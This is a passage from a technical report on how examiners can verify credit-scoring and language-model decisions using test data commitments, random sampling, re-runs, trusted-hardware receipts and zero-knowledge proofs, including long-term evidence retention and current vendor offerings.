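The lender may worry that the supervisor will pick cases that the lender's model handles badly. To rule this out, the supervisor can publish a commitment to the test data before the lender commits to its model, and open that commitment afterwards. Having the lender commit to its own test data would not help, because the lender knows the data and can train its model on them.

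Once the lender has seen the test cases, the examiner cannot safely reuse them to test the lender's next model. A TEE has an advantage here because it can hide the cases from the lender as long as the hardware's protection holds, though each published score still reveals a little about them. The examiner's cases may also differ from the lender's real applicants or become outdated as the economy changes. Accuracy is particularly hard to test because nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

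Drawing cases at random from the lender's logged decisions partly solves this problem, because the cases come from real applicants. *OATH* (2024) audits fairness on a sample of decisions already given to clients, and the sample need not grow with the number of decisions. Luck and colleagues rate OATH and FairProof as resistant to their attack, but both systems require ongoing checks while the model is in use.

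The lender must not be able to influence which applications are drawn. Uddin and colleagues propose selecting them with a nonce derived from a public source of random numbers. The draw dates would be fixed in advance so that the supervisor cannot wait for a convenient number. Their experiments used a fixed text instead of a public random source. They acknowledge that a lender could remove unfavourable applications from the pool before the draw, so it must commit to the whole pool beforehand, for example when it files its mandatory mortgage data. For the lender's other loans, numbered decision receipts in an outside log would serve the same purpose.

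Even a complete log omits people whom the lender discouraged from applying. The log must also record each applicant's demographic group. HMDA data include this for mortgages, but lenders often lack it for other loans.

Random samples also have to be large. Uddin and colleagues simulated a supervisor who wants to detect approval-rate gaps of more than 5 percentage points, with about 19% of applicants in the smaller group. When the true gap was 7 points, a sample of 1,024 applicants revealed the violation only 13% of the time, and a sample of 32,768 revealed it 89% of the time. A small lender may not make that many decisions in several years, so even an honest test may miss a moderate violation.

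## Choosing, combining and keeping the evidence

A lender with a small credit model can prove every score, while one that uses a large language model has to rely on trusted hardware or random checks for most decisions. Five questions help narrow the choice of method. Their order matters because an early answer can rule out a method regardless of the later ones.

1. Does the party under suspicion control the hardware? If so, a TEE receipt is weak evidence, and a zero-knowledge proof or an independent re-run is better.
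2. How large is the model? With thousands of parameters, the lender can prove every decision. With billions, it can prove only selected ones, and nobody has independently confirmed a complete proof for a model with more than about 13 billion.
3. How soon does someone need the evidence? A TEE can sign a receipt almost as soon as the model answers, while a proof for a large model takes minutes or longer. This matters if a payment system releases money only after checking the evidence. A loan applicant can get his answer first and the proof later.
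4. Must outsiders be able to check? An examiner with legal powers can demand the weights and run the model herself. The applicant cannot, so he needs a proof or an attestation with public reference values.
5. For how many years must the evidence last? Over a decade or more, certificates expire, companies close and cryptography weakens, so the lender has to maintain the evidence as well as store it.

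### Cheaper ways to check

Re-running the model is the simplest alternative to both techniques. Suppose the lender filed a hash of the weights at approval and timestamped a commitment to the applicant's figures on the day of the decision. The examiner can check the weights and figures against these records, run the model on her own computer and compare the scores. She learns as much about the score as she would from a proof, without relying on a circuit that might contain errors.

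The drawback is that she must see the weights and the file. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial language models, points out that customers of a closed AI service have neither the weights nor the hidden instructions that the provider adds to their requests. They also lack the random numbers the service used to choose its words.

Large models are harder to re-run exactly. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because each addition is rounded, the results differ slightly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that makes repeated runs identical to the last bit, and *DiFR* (2025) presents a way to check a model despite these differences.

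Another option is to have two or more providers run the same model, with a referee to settle disagreements. The referee compares the providers' results halfway through the computation. If they agree there, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this for about 30 rounds narrows a billion steps down to a single step, and the referee needs to compute only that step.

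This works only if at least one provider is honest. In EigenAI's version, users accept results by default, but anyone who disputes a result can have it re-run, and a dishonest operator loses a deposit. For the loan, every additional provider would have to process the applicant's file, so the applicant would have to trust each one that didn't use a TEE.

Statistical fingerprints are short summaries of the values inside a model during a run. A checker who has the model repeats the run and compares the summaries. Xia and colleagues say that fingerprints need little computation but give statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. Some methods need a powerful GPU for the check. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement and reports that, for Llama 2, its scheme adds 0.97% to the time needed to run the model, and checking takes 0.12% of that time.

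Fingerprints are useful to a lender that suspects its cloud host of running a cheaper model. They are less useful for checking the lender itself, because it can run the right model and then change the score or the cut-off.

### Random checks

If a fraction *f* of decisions is false, *n* random checks find at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

When 1% of decisions are false, 299 checks are enough for a 95% chance, because 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95. Rarer cheating needs more checks:

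| Share of decisions that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures hardly depend on the total number of decisions, so sampling saves the most for large services. They hold only if each check always detects a false decision. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, gives an example of a check that detects only 1% of false answers. If the provider falsifies 10% of its answers, each check has a 0.1% chance of finding one, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks.

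Suppose the lender makes 20,000 decisions a year, and the examiner checks 299 at random and finds nothing wrong. The examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the decisions are false, but that could still mean almost 200. The applicant's refusal had only a 1.5% chance of being in the sample. If it was not, he still needs separate evidence that his score was right.

Sampling deters cheating only if the penalty is high enough. If the lender gains *g* from each false decision and the examiner checks a fraction *q* of all decisions, the penalty has to exceed about *g*/*q*. For a gain of $1,000 and a 1.5% chance of a check, the minimum penalty is about $67,000.

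Sampling can also make it cheaper to check a single decision. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check one random path through the model instead of the whole computation. Applied to the loan, their protocol works as follows:

1. The lender runs the model and commits to the value of every neuron with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets it reveal a few values later and prove that they belong to the commitment.
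2. The examiner sends a random number, which selects a neuron in the output layer.
3. The lender reveals this neuron's value, the values in the previous layer that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The examiner recalculates the neuron's value and compares it with the one the lender revealed.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with a random neuron from the previous layer, and continue until they reach the input.

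Anchuri and colleagues found that two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. Checking a single random neuron would be simpler, but it could miss a substituted model if the neuron were in an early layer.

In the researchers' test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same computer. The evidence for one path was about 3.4 megabytes and took 12 milliseconds to check. The method distinguished the model from a closely related version on every path tested. The researchers also tried to forge internal values that would pass the check, and failed on all 3.5 million paths.

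These results concern particular attacks. If a lender changes only one neuron in a layer of 4,096, each path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of revealing the change, so the examiner would need to check about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. Anchuri and colleagues leave open how to protect against arbitrary cheating with language models. Their protocol also reveals some of the weights and internal values.

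Every secure version so far requires a live examiner to ask questions, but she does not have to ask them on the day of the decision. The lender can timestamp its commitment and answer her a year later if it has kept the internal values or can reproduce them exactly. The Llama test produced about 50 million of these values, or 100 megabytes at two bytes each.

Other systems sample parts of a computation and make a formal proof for each sampled part. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this to models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the tested configuration, the audit selects three of 161 parts, so it has only a 1.9% chance of catching a single false part. If a lender falsified one part in every decision, it would take about 160 audits to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

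The system by Song, an independent researcher, also proves random samples of the computation, but the model can run in its normal floating-point format, so the proof covers the original model rather than a rounded version. With the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The faster version took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it does not yet have a complete proof that it hides the private values. Sampling inside a computation can catch a provider that routinely uses a smaller model to save money, but it is poorly suited to catching a lender that changes one step to refuse one person.

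### Combining methods

A lender can issue a TEE receipt for every decision and make a zero-knowledge proof only when someone contests one. Confidence in the contested score then no longer depends on the chip's security. If the lender had signed a false score with a stolen key, it could not produce a matching proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues also consider on-demand audits the right setting for full proofs, because lighter methods cannot give the same guarantees there.

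The receipt and the proof are compatible only if the receipt contains commitments that the proof system can use and the protected program runs the same quantised model that the circuit describes. The lender must also keep everything it needs to make the proof later.

Contested decisions are mostly refusals, because few people who get a loan complain. If the examiner requested proofs only for contested decisions, a lender that approved its friends' applications would never have to prove those scores. She should therefore also request proofs for decisions picked at random from the numbered receipts.

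Matching receipts from two chip makers are another option, but they do not help much if the lender owns both servers, because interposer attacks affect both Intel and AMD chips.

A TEE can also protect the data while a cloud company makes a proof. The prover needs the weights and the applicant's file, and an ordinary rented server would expose both to the cloud company. If an attack on the TEE succeeds, the data may leak, but the attacker still cannot make a false proof pass.

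| Combination | Assumption it removes | Assumptions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| TEE receipts for all decisions, proofs for contested ones | That the chip computed the contested scores correctly | A sound proof system and circuit, and secure hardware for the other decisions |
| TEE receipts for all decisions, proofs for a random sample | That the chip is secure enough to prevent widespread false scores | A complete list of decisions and enough false ones for the sample to include one |
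| Matching receipts from two chip makers | That one particular chip maker is secure and honest | At least one secure chip maker, and guarded premises |
| A prover inside a TEE | That the cloud host will not read the data | Secure hardware for secrecy, and a sound proof system and circuit for correctness |

All four still need genuine input data and a trustworthy record of the time.

### Three cases

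The answers to the five questions differ for the lender's credit model, a language model that reads the loan file, and a model in a rival state's data centre:

| Question | Small credit model | Language model that reads the file | Model in a rival state's data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the suspect control the hardware? | Yes, if the lender uses its own building | No, if an unrelated cloud company hosts it | Yes, with a state's resources |
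| How large is the model? | Thousands of parameters | Billions | Possibly hundreds of billions |
| How soon does someone need the evidence? | After the decision | After the decision | Soon enough to respond to a violation |
| Must outsiders check? | The examiner, perhaps the applicant | The examiner, perhaps the applicant | Yes, the other state |
| For how many years? | At least the legal retention period | At least the legal retention period | As long as the agreement lasts |
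| Best available evidence | A proof or a re-run | TEE receipts, with proofs or re-runs for some decisions | Inspections, with re-runs on jointly controlled computers |

A lender that runs the small model on its own servers should not rely mainly on a TEE, and does not need to, because a zero-knowledge proof of a score takes under a second to generate. If only the examiner has to check the score, the lender can skip the proof and let her re-run the model. A proof is worth the extra engineering if applicants want to check their own refusals or the supplier refuses to show the examiner the model's weights.

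For the language model, the lender can rent a confidential machine from an unrelated cloud company and issue a receipt for each assessment. If the model has no more than about 13 billion parameters, the lender can also prove contested assessments and a random sample. For a larger model, the examiner can have the contested cases re-run in a TEE at a site that both she and the supplier trust. She sees only the result, not the supplier's weights. As in DeepProve, one pass over the finished text is enough to check whether the model would have been likely to choose each word, so the re-run does not have to reproduce the assessment word for word.

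The data centre is the hardest case. Two states might agree that it will run only approved models, or a company from one state might rent computers in the other. In either case, the host state controls the building and can order its staff to attack the hardware. For models whose theft would be especially dangerous, a RAND report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic requires TEEs with protection against physical attacks, but Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks that use interposers.

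The two states may also distrust each other's chip makers. Ansari notes that an international agreement could create a shared certification authority. That would address the dispute over who certifies the chips but would not stop the host from extracting a key from one.

A state cannot forge a sound proof any more easily than the lender can, as long as the cryptography is secure. But the model may be too large to prove, and a proof that the approved model produced an answer does not show that the same computers never ran a forbidden model. To check for forbidden models, inspectors would have to count the chips, compare their power use and network traffic with the declared work, and re-run a random sample of that work on computers that both states guard. Part of this would be new, since Ansari rates monitoring the energy use of individual AI requests as speculative and found no vendor that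 offers it.

### Keeping evidence for years

Suppose the refused loan was a mortgage and the dispute reaches a court in 15 years. By then, the certificate for the chip's key has probably expired. Expiry does not invalidate an earlier signature, but the court has to know that the chip signed while the certificate was valid, so it should check the certificate against the receipt's outside timestamp rather than the current date. The lender should save the certificates, revocation lists and security notices with each receipt, because the chip maker may stop publishing old ones. The court also needs any later reports of attacks on the chip.

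The outside timestamp also guards against receipts forged with a chip key stolen later, unless the timestamping service's own key leaks or its signatures become easy to forge. Before that happens, the lender should send a hash of the receipt, the old timestamp and the supporting files to another service, which signs it with a newer method. Each renewal shows that the earlier evidence existed while people could still trust its signatures. If the old hash function is weakening, the lender must rehash the original files with a stronger one, because a new signature on an old hash would still depend on the weak hash function.

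A hash identifies the model's weights but cannot restore them, so the lender also has to keep the weights. These take up about 31 kilobytes for the credit network, which has 7,800 parameters at four bytes each, and 26 gigabytes for a model with 13 billion parameters at two bytes each. The lender must also keep the settings, the software, the circuit and the random numbers used in the commitments. An independent organisation should hold an encrypted copy of these files and the key, because the supplier may close and a dishonest lender may claim to have lost an inconvenient model. If the lender cannot produce the files, the examiner should treat the loan refusal as unproved.

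Privacy rules may limit how long the lender can keep the applicant's file. The lender can make the proof before deleting the file, and the proof can still be checked afterwards. But if the lender waits for a complaint to make the proof, and has deleted the file by then, it can no longer make one for that decision.

Quantum computers would also threaten proofs that the lender has not yet made. A timestamp protects a finished proof, but if the lender's 2026 commitment uses elliptic curves, someone with a quantum computer could later open it to different weights and prove a different score, even though the commitment's timestamp is genuine. To guard against this, the lender can timestamp a SHA-256 hash of the weights and another of the applicant's figures with their random number, so that the examiner can check both directly. It could also use hash-based commitments, which Xia and colleagues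 describe as plausibly secure against quantum computers.

If the lender sent the applicant's file over a connection protected only by elliptic-curve keys, someone who recorded the traffic could decrypt it once they had a quantum computer. Commitments such as Hyrax's are safer because, with proper random masking, they hide the model's weights even from someone with unlimited computing power.

### What companies offer now

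Large companies already run AI in TEEs, mainly to protect users' privacy. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips and data centres, and in June 2026 it announced an extension to Google Cloud. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that the extension uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip. Software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that an attacker could use to extract users' data. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service, and a supervisor could keep a similar list of approved chips for the lender.

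Not all of these protections were in place when Apple announced the extension. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), the company planned to add the rest gradually during beta testing. Apple also said it would publish the software for inspection and give researchers access to test machines. Meta also has a TEE service, for WhatsApp.

Both services aim to keep the operator from reading users' data, which is different from proving a year later how a decision was made. Apple's service is meant to be stateless, so it should not keep a user's data after answering the request, but the examiner needs a lasting record of the inputs and outputs.

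Ansari examined documentation, mostly dated May 2026, for the main hosted services for businesses (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock) and found no zkML product. Ansari estimates that zkML is roughly five to ten years from deployment, as are certificates for individual outputs, which resemble decision receipts. TEE attestation for hosted models is roughly two to three years away, a wait Ansari attributes to the vendors' product decisions rather than to missing technology.

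These estimates may be too pessimistic for a lender willing to use other suppliers. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, and Microsoft already offers a confidential language-model service on Azure. Specialist start-ups are also further along, although there is less independent evidence for some of their products. Phala rents out TEE-based machines, and Lagrange Labs has released DeepProve's code. However, DeepProve's published tests cover only small language models, and Attestable's claim for a much larger one remains unconfirmed. A lender can therefore rent attested machines and prove a small credit model with existing software, but relying on proofs for a large language model would be a considerable risk.

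A start-up supplier may close long before a mortgage ends, so the lender should choose evidence that the examiner can check without the supplier's help. The lender should also get the verification software, its source code and all the reference values before making the first decision.
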